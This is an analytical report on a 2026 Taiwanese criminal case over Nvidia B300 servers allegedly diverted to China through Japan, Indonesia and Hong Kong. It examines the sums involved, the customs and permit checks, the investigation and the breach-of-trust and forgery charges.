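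When the case opened, prosecutors accused the suspects of trying to ship servers to China, Hong Kong and Macau, according to the Taipei Times' *Prosecutors seek to detain trio over AI chip smuggling* (2026). The August account still includes Hong Kong, as a stop for eight machines, but does not include Macau among the completed routes.

An official who looked only at the declared destination, Japan or Indonesia, would have had little reason to object. Both countries have a real market for AI servers, and Chinese companies lawfully rent Nvidia chips in Japan that they could not import, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan authorities arrest three on suspicion of smuggling Nvidia chips to China*. American rules did not yet require a licence to send such servers to Indonesian data centres; that requirement began in November 2026. It would have been more useful to ask why a company that had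 promised to run its servers in Taiwan was exporting them, but a customs officer could ask that only if somebody had passed on the promise.

The 16 servers sent directly to China are harder to explain, because that is where American rules most plainly barred them from going. The only export check on this route was in Taiwan, while on the other routes officials in a second country also had a chance to notice the cargo. News accounts do not describe the papers that accompanied these 16 servers.

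### How the authorities along the route responded

When the Japanese route came to light, Tom's Hardware reported that Japan's customs bureau and economy ministry had not commented publicly or confirmed whether they had been in contact with Taiwan. Tom's Hardware found the choice of Japan surprising because the country is known for strict customs enforcement. That reputation may also have made the route attractive, since countries tend to scrutinize exports to trusted allies less.

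Hong Kong's government, by contrast, has long maintained that it enforces United Nations sanctions but not measures that other countries adopt on their own, so Taiwanese prosecutors could not count on it to enforce the American ban. Hong Kong does have its own licensing system for strategic goods, which can cover powerful computers, and a false declaration there might have broken local law.

Indonesian officials would be best placed to complete the record, since 50 of the servers passed through the country. Import and re-export declarations would show who received the servers and who sent them on. They might also show whether the servers ever left the port, which would help establish whether an Indonesian company had bought them or had only let its name be used in the paperwork.

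Asked about the arrests on 22 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that it was "not a question about foreign affairs" and that he was not aware of the matter, according to Asia Times. Beijing claims that Taiwan belongs to China, so it does not treat the case as a foreign matter.

### Proceeds or profit

Prosecutors allege that the US$21.2 million from the 74 completed sales went to the real head of Flying Tiger. Focus Taiwan calls this money "illicit proceeds", which could mean everything the buyers paid. 王 calls it 不法獲利 (unlawful gain), which normally means what was left after costs. *中国に転売禁止のサーバーを転売 エヌビディア社員ら8人を起訴＝基隆地検／台湾* (2026), from the agency's Japanese service, フォーカス台湾, also describes an unlawful gain.

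The difference most likely arose in translation. Focus Taiwan is the English service of the Central News Agency, and its article carries the byline of Wang Chao-yu (王朝鈺), who also wrote the Chinese version.

The arithmetic also points to profit. At about US$287,000 a server, the sum is too small to be the full price:

| Measure | US dollars per server |
|---|---|
| Sum attributed to the head of Flying Tiger | about 287,000 |
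| Value given in Taiwan in May | more than 312,000 |
| Ordinary price, as implied by The Next Web | a little over 500,000 |
| Reported price in China | about 1 million |

The US$287,000 must be all or part of the markup on each server, not the whole selling price. If it were the whole price, Flying Tiger would have lost at least US$25,000 on every server, or more than US$200,000 if it had paid the ordinary price. Nobody would set up a foreign company and recruit insiders to sell scarce machines at a loss.

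The sum may also be what the fugitive Chen actually received. If the Chinese companies' money went up the supply chain to pay for the servers and Chen kept only the difference, his receipts and his profit would be nearly the same, and both the English and Chinese descriptions would be accurate. The reports do not explain how prosecutors calculated the sum, so it is unclear whether prosecutors deducted freight or the shares other defendants allegedly took.

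In November, SETN put the gain at more than NT$680 million, slightly above the NT$675 million that 王 gave in August. A small change in the exchange rate would explain the difference, and there is no sign that prosecutors have found more money.

### What the buyers probably paid

The figure reported in May is the least reliable of the prices. According to Asia Times, prosecutors said each server cost over NT$10 million, which is a minimum and may have been a quick valuation of seized goods. Super Micro's customers probably paid closer to the ordinary price of a little over US$500,000. The exact price depends on each server's memory, storage and networking, and Flying Tiger's invoices are not public.

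At US$500,000 to US$550,000 each, the 74 servers would have cost between US$37 million and US$41 million. Adding Chen's US$21.2 million brings the total to about US$58 million to US$62 million, or roughly US$790,000 to US$840,000 per server. That price would be more than 50% above cost but below the US$1 million reported for a B300 server in China.

The remaining gap could have several causes. The buyers may have been traders who expected to resell at a profit. Some of the money may have gone to insiders and shippers before it reached Chen. Black-market prices also change quickly, and the US$1 million figure dates from August 2026, after the arrests had made supply riskier. With so few prices available, the estimate is good enough to distinguish profit from revenue but not to work out each person's share.

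Chinese buyers were paying this premium even though Washington had agreed to let them buy the older H200. Asia Times reported in May that no H200s had been shipped to China because Beijing was urging companies to buy from domestic chipmakers such as Huawei. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that month that the company's share of the Chinese market for AI processors had fallen from about 95 per cent to effectively zero. Companies that wanted current Nvidia hardware inside China in the first half of 2026 therefore faced obstacles from both governments. They could rent computing power abroad or buy Chinese chips, but some evidently thought a smuggled B300 was worth far more than its ordinary price.

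At the same ordinary price, the 56 servers stopped in Taiwan were worth US$28 million to US$31 million, so their seizure may have cost more than the US$21.2 million Chen allegedly gained from the completed sales. Who bears that loss depends on who had paid for the servers. 葉 reports that Albatron advanced the purchase money on Flying Tiger's behalf, which would have left the distributor exposed whenever its customer was slow to pay. If Chinese buyers had already paid for the third sale, the loss could be theirs.

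An advance of this kind should have worried Albatron's finance department. A lender would normally ask how the borrower intended to repay. An honest answer from Flying Tiger would have revealed the Chinese buyers. If it had claimed it would earn the money by renting out computing power, the next question would have been where it planned to run the servers.

### The Albatron invoices

Prosecutors also traced a smaller sum out of Albatron. A man named Ho, the head of Quintai Electronics (昆泰) and a friend of Lin of Super Micro, allegedly issued four false invoices to Lu. About NT$39.16 million of Albatron's assets left the company through these invoices, according to Focus Taiwan. This is roughly US$1.2 million at the exchange rate implied by 王's figures.

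In a false invoice scheme, one company bills another for goods or services it never supplied, and the second company records the payment as a business expense. According to Focus Taiwan, the purpose in this case was to conceal the flow of illicit proceeds. This suggests that the payments distributed money from the server sales among the people who had arranged them, but the published reports do not show who ended up with it.

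An auditor can test such an invoice by checking whether someone ordered the goods, someone received them, and the supplier could have provided them. Four payments averaging nearly NT$10 million to one supplier would be worth checking this way. The check is much less reliable if the chief executive can both approve the payment and tell staff to confirm the delivery, so the auditor would want to see the goods or speak to someone who did not answer to Lu.

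The evidence appears stronger for this part of the case than for most of the rest. According to 王, Ho and Lu admitted all the offences they were accused of and cooperated with investigators. 王 does not say this of Lin, the third person accused over the invoices. A court still has to decide whether the confessions are reliable and what they prove about Lin.

It is unclear how the NT$39.16 million relates to Chen's US$21.2 million, so the two should not simply be added. If Albatron's money came from its part in the server sales, the sums could be different portions of the same payments from China. Alternatively, Albatron's shareholders may have lost money that had nothing to do with Chen's markup. Prosecutors also treat the invoices as a loss to Albatron, a listed company, whereas the allegation about Chen concerns money he made by reselling goods he had promised to keep.

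### How much computing power reached China

Together, the 592 B300 processors in the 74 servers could perform roughly 2.7 quintillion (million trillion) 8-bit operations a second. A Chinese company would need some 9,000 H20s or about 1,350 H200s to match this on paper. Real performance would be lower, particularly if the buyers could not connect the servers well.

The 592 B300s could have trained V3, the model that the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in December 2024, in about twelve weeks if DeepSeek had used them with the same efficiency as its own processors. DeepSeek reported training V3 in just under two months on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s, which perform 8-bit arithmetic at about the same speed as the H200. V3 was among the strongest openly available models of its time, but by late 2026 it was two generations or more behind the best.

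The servers could also run models for users. Each has about 2,300 gigabytes of fast processor memory, and V3 needs roughly 700 gigabytes at 8-bit precision, so a single server could hold three copies of it. The 74 machines allegedly went to more than one buyer. If they ended up in separate data centres, each could still run models, but nobody could easily use them together to train a large one.

The number is modest compared with a big commercial order. In June 2026 the Taiwanese manufacturer ASRock Rack announced that it had sold 587 servers with Nvidia's B200 processors for an AI data centre in Thailand (方, 2026, *永擎拿下587台B200大單 助攻建設泰國AI資料中心*). The B200 and B300 have similar speeds on 8-bit numbers. If the servers in that order also hold eight processors each, they contain 4,696 processors, and the machines that allegedly reached China amount to about an eighth of the Thai order.

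The largest American sites are much bigger still. OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, has a planned capacity of about 1.2 gigawatts. The 74 servers would need around 1.4 to 1.6 megawatts, including cooling and electrical losses, or a little over 0.1 per cent of Abilene's planned capacity. Power is a rough measure because newer equipment does more work per watt, but no reasonable adjustment would make the two similar in scale.

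The loss therefore made little difference to the balance of computing power between the United States and China. It could still have helped the companies that received the servers considerably, especially if they had been using H20s or had no advanced processors at all. Its importance for export control also depends on how many similar shipments went undetected. Even at the higher estimate of US$62 million, the 74 completed sales are worth about 2.5 per cent of the US$2.5 billion that Joseph Chen of Digitimes reported for the American case.

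## Stopping the last shipment and building the case

Customs officers stopped the last 56 servers after finding irregularities in an export bound for a company in Japan, the Taipei Times (2026) reported. By then, Nvidia and Super Micro had approved the buyer, and 74 servers had left Taiwan.

### How Taiwan clears a sensitive export

Before goods leave Taiwan, the exporter or its customs broker files an electronic declaration listing their name, tariff code, quantity, value, destination and buyer. Customs software assigns the declaration to one of three channels. Goods in the first, C1, leave without further checks. In C2 officers read the documents, and in C3 they also examine the cargo. Most exports go through C1 because Taiwan ships too much for officers to open every container. The software relies mainly on what exporters declare, so customs also needs random inspections and tip-offs to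 catch false descriptions.

Before exporting goods on Taiwan's control list, companies also need a strategic high-tech commodities permit from the International Trade Administration, part of the Ministry of Economic Affairs. Customs can then compare the shipment with what the permit allows. Under the ministry's *Regulations Governing the Export and Import of Strategic High-tech Commodities* (2023), a permit normally lasts six months and can cover several shipments.

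The applicant must truthfully declare who will use the goods and for what, and supply the sale documents. It must also provide an assurance about their use from the importing country's government, the foreign importer or the end user. An assurance from the importer or end user is much weaker evidence than a government certificate because, unlike a government official, they have a stake in the sale. The end-user statement that Flying Tiger gave Super Micro had the same weakness.

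The regulations relax the requirement for some exports to Japan and the United States. One exemption covers small consignments worth less than NT$300,000, far below the value of the 56 AI servers, which prosecutors put at about NT$10 million each. A second covers exporters whose internal compliance programme the trade administration has approved, but reports of the case do not suggest that any of the trading companies had this approval.

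A Taiwanese exporter of goods previously imported into Taiwan must also attach the re-export approval of the country they came from, if that country requires it. A genuine sale to a Japanese data centre needed no American licence in the spring of 2026, so an official who believed the Japanese end user was real would have had no reason to ask for one.

Taiwan's control list also differs from the American one. In May the Taipei Times noted that Taipei had long been reluctant to match Washington's curbs on AI processors. Taiwan bases its list on the European Union's, which rates computers mainly by their speed on 64-bit numbers. Scientific simulations need this arithmetic, but AI mostly doesn't, and Nvidia gave the B300 little capacity for it. Taiwan's list therefore doesn't cover a B300 server for its AI speed alone, although it may cover the server under another entry, such as those for encryption.

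Even so, exporters must tell the truth about unlisted goods. On the day the case became public, the trade administration warned companies against falsifying papers, swapping goods and altering labels, and said that exporters must follow the export rules of other major countries as well as Taiwan's, the Central News Agency reported.

### The papers for Japan

Prosecutors said in May that the suspects had falsified both the name and the destination of the goods, according to Focus Taiwan's *Three detained over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips to Hong Kong*. Taiwan News reported that the false name allegedly made the technology seem less important than it was. An officer can check such a description by opening the crate. A server with eight B300 processors is hard to mistake for an ordinary computer because it weighs more than 100 kilograms and carries model and serial numbers.

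The destination is harder to check. The eight servers that had already left went to Japan before going on to Hong Kong, so a shipping document naming a Japanese port could have been accurate. The important question was whether the Japanese company would keep the machines. An officer could have asked it for a lease and proof of its electricity supply, just as Nvidia and Super Micro could have asked Flying Tiger for the same evidence.

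Some defendants allegedly created fake websites and falsified information to get around export restrictions, the Associated Press reported. A website is poor evidence for an export because the applicant can build it. If the site appears to belong to the foreign buyer, an official can look the buyer up in the Japanese company register and call a phone number found somewhere other than the site. If it appears to be the manufacturer's product page, the official can check the manufacturer's real site or send the manufacturer the serial number.

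In this case, asking Super Micro would probably have been enough, because the company held Flying Tiger's end-user statement and would have had no record of a Japanese operator.

News reports do not identify the irregularities officers noticed, so it is hard to tell how much the permit system helped stop the shipment. If officers asked for a permit and the exporter had none, or supported its answer with invented material, the system worked as intended. But officers could also have stopped the cargo because its weight or appearance did not match the declaration, or because someone had warned them.

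### Why the earlier shipments got through

Prosecutors have not publicly explained why the earlier shipments got through. The first 66 servers left in three batches, and 50 of those servers went through Indonesia. If each batch took a single route, those 50 were split between at most two batches, so at least one batch contained 25 or more. Customs therefore missed at least one large shipment, so size alone does not explain why officers stopped the last one.

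The earlier declarations may have gone through C1, in which case no officer would have looked at them, or officers may have read the papers and believed them. Customs could fix the first problem by selecting more shipments for inspection, but fixing the second would require officers to confirm the papers with somebody other than the exporter.

One of the defendants, Yu, ran a customs brokerage. Customs authorities rely on brokers to file accurate declarations, and brokers know which documents officers expect to see. If Yu took part as alleged, customs lost one of its usual safeguards. His involvement would not explain why the last shipment failed, unless he had no part in that shipment or officers had begun to watch his filings.

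Investigators should be able to find the answer. Customs keeps each declaration and a record of the channel it went through, and the trade administration would know whether anyone had applied for a permit. Exporters of listed goods must keep their documents for five years, and the authorities can demand papers showing where the goods ended up. The first of these servers left no earlier than September 2025, so the five years won't end for some time.

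### Searches and detentions

The searches began on 20 May 2026, when prosecutors sent the Keelung investigation brigade of Taiwan's coast guard, which also investigates smuggling, to 12 places in Taipei, New Taipei, Taoyuan and Taichung, including the suspects' homes and offices. According to Focus Taiwan, the brigade seized phones, computers, account books, luxury cars, NT$9 million and 50 servers. The phones and account books were probably the most useful for the investigation that followed, since investigators could not tell from the servers who had helped to buy them. The Taipei Times called the operation Taiwan's first crackdown on semiconductor smuggling.

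Prosecutors questioned three men overnight and asked the Keelung District Court to detain them without outside contact. The court agreed on 21 May because it found reason to suspect them of forgery and other crimes, and thought they might flee, tamper with evidence or coordinate stories with witnesses. At this stage a Taiwanese court decides only whether the suspicion is strong enough and detention is necessary, not whether the suspects are guilty. The concern about witnesses was reasonable, because investigators had not yet searched the companies that sold the servers or were supposed to house them.

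On 29 June, investigators searched another 12 places in a second operation. These included Super Micro's Asia-Pacific headquarters in New Taipei and the premises of Albatron and Chief Telecom (王, 2026, *輝達晶片伺服器銷中港澳 檢搜美超微等3公司聲押3人*). Investigators brought in four Super Micro sales employees, one Albatron manager and one person from Chief Telecom. Prosecutors asked the court to detain three of the six and released two on bail of NT$100,000 and NT$50,000. Neither of those two appears to be among the nine people later charged.

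In the third operation, investigators searched the home and office of Chang of Nvidia on 24 July and questioned him, and a judge approved his detention, TechNews reported four days later.

| Operation | People detained | Position given in August |
|---|---|---|
| 20–21 May | Yu, Wang and Chen | Heads of Chance See and Long Wins; general manager of Flying Tiger |
| 29–30 June | Lin, Wang and Lu | Two sales managers at Super Micro; chief executive of Albatron |
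| 24–28 July | Chang | Manager at Nvidia |

Prosecutors did not name the three men detained in May, so the first row is an inference, though a strong one. Focus Taiwan spelled one surname "You" in May and "Yu" in August, but the Chinese character is 游 both times, and only one defendant has it. The Wang detained in May cannot be Wang of Super Micro, whom the court detained at the end of June. The Chen in custody cannot be the alleged real head of Flying Tiger, who was still a fugitive in August. 王 also described all three as the formal or actual heads of companies, and Focus Taiwan reported three companies linked to them, which would fit Chance See, Long Wins and Flying Tiger.

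The investigation went up the supply chain, from the people accused of moving the servers to those accused of selling them, and then to the man accused of getting the order approved. This order is natural when a case begins with a stopped shipment, because investigators need messages, bank records or testimony to connect the cargo with decisions made inside a manufacturer months earlier. The other two defendants, Tsai of Chief Telecom and Ho, who is accused over the Albatron invoices, were not among the seven people in custody at the end of July.

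Limits on detention may have influenced the timing of the indictment. Taiwanese law allows suspects to be detained for two months before charges, and a court can extend this once by another two months. Prosecutors therefore had until about 21 September to charge the first three men or release them. They charged everyone on 24 August, four weeks before the deadline, which allowed them to present the scheme as a whole but left only a month after Chang's detention to prepare the case against him.

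That case relies heavily on his role in the approval. Prosecutors called him the "key figure" in "authorizing the release of the B300 GPUs" and accused him of a "clearly poor attitude" after the offence, the Associated Press reported. In indictments, Taiwanese prosecutors often use that phrase for defendants who have denied the charges or shown no remorse. If prosecutors meant that he denied the charges, his denial is consistent with Nvidia's later position that he did not know about the diversion. He is one of four defendants for whom prosecutors want the maximum five-year sentence.

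### From 50 servers to 56

The 50 servers seized in May were probably among the 56 in the indictment. The August figures for the last sale, eight servers delivered and 56 stopped, add up to 64. In May, prosecutors had reported 50 servers seized and "more than 10" sent to Hong Kong through a third place. If they were describing the same sale, the other 14 servers would have been sent, which fits "more than 10".

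On this reading, investigators first thought that 14 servers had left and later found that six of them were still in Taiwan. That would explain why the number stopped rose by six and the number sent to Hong Kong fell to eight. The match could still be a coincidence, since "more than 10" would fit other numbers too. 王 still gave the seized total as 50 on 30 June, so investigators probably found or recounted the other six after that.

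Reports also differ on where the authorities seized the machines. The Korea Times' *Nvidia worker among 9 charged in Taiwan chip smuggling case* (2026) said the 56 were seized at the border, while Focus Taiwan's report in May listed the 50 among items found in the searches. Both could be right if customs refused to let the cargo leave and the coast guard seized it later, at the port or at a warehouse to which the owners had returned it. The seizure record for each serial number would show where the authorities seized the machines and how many they seized.

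### How the companies responded

The Next Web's *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China* reported that prosecutors had charged neither Nvidia nor Super Micro as a company. Super Micro has said it is not a target of the investigation, according to Sun Media.

Super Micro has presented the case as a result of its own cooperation. On 2 July, after reports of the second operation, it denied that any government agency had searched its Taiwan office and said the week's events showed its continuing work with the authorities, according to TechNews. The denial contradicts 王's account, which gives the location of the office. The company may have let investigators in and given them what they wanted, and so not considered the visit a search. A warrant, if there was one, would settle whether it was.

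Super Micro plausibly did cooperate, since it had the delivery list, the end-user statements and the suspected employees' e-mails, all of which investigators needed. But its claim that this led to the arrests of Lin and Wang also serves its interests, because it looks better if it reported its own staff than if the authorities caught them. The phones and account books seized in May could have led investigators to the same two men.

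By August, Super Micro was calling them former employees, but it has not made clear when they left or whether it dismissed them. They may not be among the people it dismissed after its inquiry into the American case.

Nvidia said less at first. When prosecutors charged Chang, Nvidia spokesman Patrick Rutherford promised to work with the authorities to "resolve the allegations as quickly as possible", but neither defended Chang nor distanced the company from him. By November Nvidia was openly disputing the charges, arguing that the authorities had accused the wrong man. Super Micro, by contrast, had taken credit for the arrests of its employees.

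The difference is awkward for Nvidia because Jensen Huang commented publicly on Super Micro's compliance in May, when the only people in custody were the three men from the trading and customs companies. About two months later, investigators detained an Nvidia employee.

Huang has also argued that smuggled data centres are a dead end because their owners cannot get service, updates or support. The Next Web accepted that this might be true of a large data centre but thought a determined buyer could maintain 74 servers without official help. The estimated prices support that view, since buyers who paid around US$800,000 for a server presumably expected it to run long enough to earn the money back. With dozens of identical machines, they could also take parts from one to repair another.

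Albatron and Chief Telecom both told investors in June that they were cooperating and that their business was normal. Chief Telecom added that it only provides data-centre space and has no right to interfere with customers' equipment. That would explain why its staff might not open or move a tenant's servers, but not how the company could fail to notice that a tenant expecting 130 of them was using almost no electricity, since data centres meter power and usually charge for it.

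The Taipei Exchange, where Albatron's shares trade, fined the company NT$1 million after finding serious faults in the design and operation of its sales and purchasing controls, SETN reported. The fine is only about a tenth of the value prosecutors put on one server in May. The finding about design matters more, because it means the exchange did not blame the problem entirely on a dishonest chief executive. The exchange also ordered Albatron to submit a plan for correcting the faults and said it would monitor the company's progress.

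## Choosing charges under Taiwanese law

Breaking an American export rule is not in itself a crime in Taiwan, and Taiwan has no criminal offence of exporting advanced chips to China, as Domino Theory pointed out. The Keelung prosecutors therefore built their case on the false documents and the harm employees allegedly did to their employers. American law still matters indirectly, since prosecutors allege that employees of Nvidia and Super Micro betrayed their employers by helping a buyer cheat procedures that exist because of US rules.

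### Which exports are crimes

Taiwan does punish some exports of strategic high-tech goods without a permit. Under the Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Foreign Trade Act* (2019), the penalty depends largely on where the goods go:

| Conduct | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Exporting strategic high-tech goods to a restricted region without permission | Crime: up to five years in prison, a fine of up to NT$3 million, or both |
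| Importing such goods and then, without permission, changing their declared use or end user so that they serve to make weapons such as missiles | Crime: the same |
| Exporting such goods to any other region without permission | Administrative: a fine of NT$60,000 to NT$3 million, a trading ban of one month to a year, or loss of registration |
| Obtaining a trade permit by fraud | Administrative: a warning, or a fine or trading ban in the same ranges, with loss of registration in serious cases |

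The ministry decides which goods are strategic and which regions are restricted. Its list of goods leaves out advanced AI processors because it is based on a European list that leaves them out. The Next Web attributes that omission to a Russian veto in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that agree on common export controls.

The list of regions creates a second obstacle. For mainland China, the ministry has long restricted only certain chipmaking equipment, such as lithography and etching machines. Even if a B300 server needed a permit for some other reason, such as its encryption, sending it to China without one would probably have led to a fine rather than prison.

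The gap therefore lies more in the ministry's lists than in the act. Changing the lists could not help with this case, because Taiwanese courts cannot convict people of something that was not a crime when they did it. Domino Theory reported that the ministry urged Taiwanese companies in March 2026 to follow international export controls. But a company that ignored that advice when exporting an unlisted product would not have committed an export crime.

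The fines are also small compared with the alleged profits. The NT$3 million maximum is about a third of the NT$9.1 million that the fugitive Chen allegedly gained on each server. Taiwan's general law on administrative penalties allows an agency to exceed a maximum fine to take away the gain, but the agency first has to establish what the gain was.

Under Article 27, if an employee commits an export crime in the course of business, a court can also fine the company. The Criminal Code has no such general rule, which helps explain why all nine defendants are individuals and Flying Tiger, the company that made the promises, is not among them.

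### The offences prosecutors used

Prosecutors relied on two parts of the Criminal Code, and on the Securities and Exchange Act for the money taken out of Albatron. News reports give the document charge only as 偽造文書, the title of a whole chapter of the code. Two offences in that chapter could fit, and they carry different sentences:

| Offence | What prosecutors must prove | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
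| Forging a private document, or using a forged one | Someone made a document in another's name without authority, and it could harm the public or another person | Up to five years |
| False entry in a business document, or using such a document | Someone knowingly recorded an untruth in a document made in the course of their work, and it could harm the public or another person | Up to three years, or a fine |
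| Breach of trust | Someone who manages another's affairs violated their duty, meaning to make an unlawful gain or harm that other, and caused a loss to the other's property or other interests | Up to five years, a fine of up to NT$500,000, or both |
| Aggravated breach of trust (Securities and Exchange Act) | A director, supervisor or manager of a company that has issued securities violated their duty or embezzled its assets for their own or another's benefit, and the company lost at least NT$5 million | Three to ten years, and possibly a fine of NT$10 million to NT$200 million |

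The first two offences differ in whose name is on the document. Chen Min-yen was Flying Tiger's general manager, so he presumably had authority to sign its end-user statement. If the contents were false, the statement fits the three-year offence better than the five-year one. The same is true of an export declaration that a company or its broker files in its own name with a false description of the goods.

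The fictitious lease that 三立新聞網 describes could be more serious. If someone drew it up in Chief Telecom's name without authority, that would be forgery in the strict sense. If Tsai had authority to issue it, it would be a false business document. According to other accounts of the indictment, the visitors saw only a genuine quotation, which would be neither a forgery nor a false business document, even if the defendants used it to mislead.

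Taiwanese law treats electronic records as documents, but Chang of Nvidia allegedly vouched for the site in an e-mail under his own name, so the e-mail alone could support only the lesser offence. To get the five years they want for him, prosecutors must prove either breach of trust or that he knowingly took part in using a document someone else had forged.

The document offences have an advantage for prosecutors because they require only that the document could cause harm, not that anyone has lost anything. A false statement about where controlled servers will run could harm the seller by exposing it to penalties in the United States.

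Breach of trust applies most directly to employees. Chang managed Nvidia's affairs, Lin and Wang managed Super Micro's, Lu managed Albatron's and Tsai managed Chief Telecom's. Chen Min-yen, Yu of Chance See and Wang of Long Wins had no such duty to the manufacturers. The Criminal Code lets a court convict outsiders who join in an offence of this kind, though it may reduce their sentences. The court can therefore convict these three of breach of trust only if it is proved that at least one insider committed it. Otherwise, only the document charges would remain.

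### Eight defendants or nine

Eight people face the forgery and breach of trust charges over the servers. Lin, Lu and Ho face separate charges under the Securities and Exchange Act over the false invoices at Albatron, according to 三立新聞網's *輝達資深經理、美超微內鬼助攻！非法轉賣B300伺服器到中國起訴9人*.

| Defendant | Position | Forgery and breach of trust over the servers | Securities and Exchange Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang | Manager, Nvidia | Yes | |
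| Lin | Sales manager, Super Micro | Yes | Yes |
| Wang | Sales manager, Super Micro | Yes | |
| Lu | Chief executive, Albatron | Yes | Yes |
| Tsai | Project manager, Chief Telecom | Yes | |
| Chen Min-yen | General manager, Flying Tiger | Yes | |
| Wang | Alleged real head of Long Wins | Yes | |
| Yu | Head of Chance See | Yes | |
| Ho | Head of Quintai | | Yes |

Reports that count eight defendants leave out Ho, because he faces charges only in the Albatron matter. Ho and Lin held no post at Albatron. Like the outsiders in the server case, they can be guilty of the securities offence only through someone who held a post at the company, in this case Lu.

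TaiwanPlus' *Nvidia Manager Among Nine Indicted Over China Chip Sales* lists "illegal exports" among the charges. The phrase describes what the defendants allegedly did, but the other accounts of the indictment don't include an export offence. TaiwanPlus also mentions embezzlement of more than US$1 million, which matches the Albatron invoices.

The fugitive Chen is not in the table because prosecutors have not charged him. Taiwanese courts generally cannot try an absent defendant, but he would have to stay away for a long time to escape prosecution, since the limitation period for an offence with a five-year maximum sentence is 20 years. Prosecutors say the US$21.2 million went to him. A trial of the other eight will not by itself recover it, but a court can confiscate criminal proceeds without convicting the person who received them.

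### What the sellers lost

The weakest part of the breach of trust charge is the claim that the employees caused a loss. They allegedly brought in an order worth more than US$65 million. Super Micro sold 130 servers, presumably at its normal price, and Nvidia sold the processors inside them.

A 2025 judgment of the New Taipei District Court (臺灣新北地方法院, *刑事判決 114年度易字第1017號*) shows the contrast with an ordinary case. A salesman at an electronics company told a customer that his employer had internal problems and that another firm would take over its orders. His wife had founded that firm but did not know what he was doing. The court measured the employer's loss as the diverted orders, which came to NT$17,156,193 over about two years. A 2025 judgment of the Shilin District Court in Taipei (臺灣士林地方法院, *刑事判決 114年度易字第90號*) is similar in that a chief technology officer ran his own company without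 his employer's knowledge.

Prosecutors in Keelung cannot count lost orders in this way. They also cannot easily claim that the manufacturers lost the profit from the high price in China, because US rules barred the manufacturers from selling there without a licence, so they had no lawful way to make that profit.

Their public answer is that the defendants acted for enormous profit, "increasing corporate compliance costs, and severely damaging our nation's international image", the Taipei Times reported. Only the first half of that helps with breach of trust, because the loss must fall on the person or company whose affairs the defendant managed, and none of the defendants managed Taiwan's affairs. Damage to the country's image can't count as that loss, though it may affect the sentence.

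Compliance costs at least fall on the right victims, Nvidia and Super Micro. Both companies have held internal inquiries, though Super Micro's was reportedly connected with the American case. A defence lawyer could argue that these costs came from the discovery of the scheme, not from the sale. Almost any employer that catches an employee breaking its rules spends something on an investigation, so if that were enough, the requirement of a loss would exclude hardly any cases. Prosecutors would also have to separate the cost of this case from what the companies were already spending because of pressure from Washington.

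A better argument would be that the defendants exposed the companies to American penalties. US regulators can impose civil fines for an unlicensed export even on a seller that did not know about it. This risk is financial and began with the sale. But no such penalty over these servers has become public, so the court would have to treat the risk of a fine as a loss.

The wording of the offence leaves some room for this, because it covers "other interests" as well as property. Taiwan's Supreme Court has read those words to mean economic interests, including gains a company could expect but loses. A serious risk of a large fine might qualify, while damage to a company's reputation would probably qualify only if the company lost business as a result. Taiwanese lawyers often look to German criminal law, where the same problem has arisen. In 2010 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court accepted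 that a risk could amount to a loss, but required judges to quantify the loss where possible and not to infer it from the breach of duty alone. That ruling doesn't bind a judge in Keelung, but a careful defence lawyer would ask for the same standard.

Albatron has the clearest potential loss. If Flying Tiger has not repaid what Albatron reportedly advanced for the 56 servers stopped in Taiwan, worth around US$30 million, the distributor has lost money on a deal that its chief executive allegedly arranged. That loss would support the charge against Lu. It would do less to show that Chang harmed Nvidia or that Lin and Wang harmed Super Micro, since harm to each employer is a separate question.

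If the court finds a violation of duty but no loss, it could still consider attempted breach of trust, which is also a crime in Taiwan. Prosecutors would have to show that the defendants at least accepted that their employer might suffer a loss. A defendant who believed nobody would find out might deny accepting that risk, but anyone who knew how strictly the companies controlled these sales must have known the reason for those controls.

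Nvidia defends Chang on the question of knowledge rather than loss, saying its inquiry suggests he did not know about the diversion. If so, he may have been careless, but carelessness is not breach of trust. Prosecutors do not have to show that he was paid, but they must show that he intended an unlawful gain for himself or somebody else.

Nvidia, the supposed victim, has sided with Chang, which is unusual. Its support cannot end the case, because prosecutors do not normally need a complaint from the victim to pursue breach of trust. But Nvidia's view of what Chang's job required, and of whether he did it, will be important evidence. Super Micro has sided against its two former employees, Lin and Wang, so prosecutors may find the charge easier to prove against them.

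### The sentences sought

Prosecutors asked for the five-year maximum for Chang and three others, whom 王 does not name. They cited Chang's alleged role in the approval and his concealment of Flying Tiger's finances, and said he gave evasive answers about the order and tried to shift the blame. This suggests he talked to investigators but they didn't believe him. If the court accepts Nvidia's account, Chang may have seemed evasive because he didn't know the answers.

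Prosecutors asked the court to be lenient with Ho and Lu because both had confessed and cooperated. 王 reports this together with the Albatron invoices, so it is unclear whether Lu's confession also covers the servers. If it does, he could be a valuable witness, since both known introductions to Chinese buyers allegedly went through him. But a Taiwanese court cannot convict on a confession or a co-defendant's testimony alone, so prosecutors would still need messages or payment records to support what he told them.

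Whether Ho and Lu go to prison could depend on whether they qualify for a reduced sentence. The securities offence has a three-year minimum, and judges can suspend a sentence only if it is two years or less. But the Securities and Exchange Act provides for a reduction of up to half if a defendant confesses during the investigation and hands over all the proceeds. A full reduction would lower the minimum to 18 months and make a suspended sentence possible. News accounts do not mention whether either man has returned any money.

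TaiwanPlus reported that prosecutors wanted up to six years in prison, which conflicts with 王's figure of five. Five years is the maximum sentence for a single count of forgery or breach of trust, so a six-year request would have to involve several offences or the securities charge. Lin is the obvious candidate, since he faces both sets of charges and 王 does not list him among those who confessed. TaiwanPlus may also have made a mistake.

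The maximum sentence for forgery and breach of trust together may be less than ten years. In a 2025 case in Keelung (臺灣基隆地方法院, *刑事判決 114年度訴字第149號*), the defendant had taken money from an apartment complex and used forged private documents. The judge treated the two offences as one act, applied only the more serious of them and imposed two years. If the judges in the server case do the same, the maximum will be five years for a defendant who faces only the server charges, unless they find that he committed several separate acts.

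Courts often give much less than the maximum. The salesman in the New Taipei case and the technology officer in the Shilin case each received one year, and the salesman's sentence was suspended for three years on condition that he compensate his employer. Three judgments are too few to show a pattern, and the sums in the Keelung server case are far larger. Still, five years for breach of trust would be severe, especially for a first offender whose employer made money on the sale.

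### The case after the indictment

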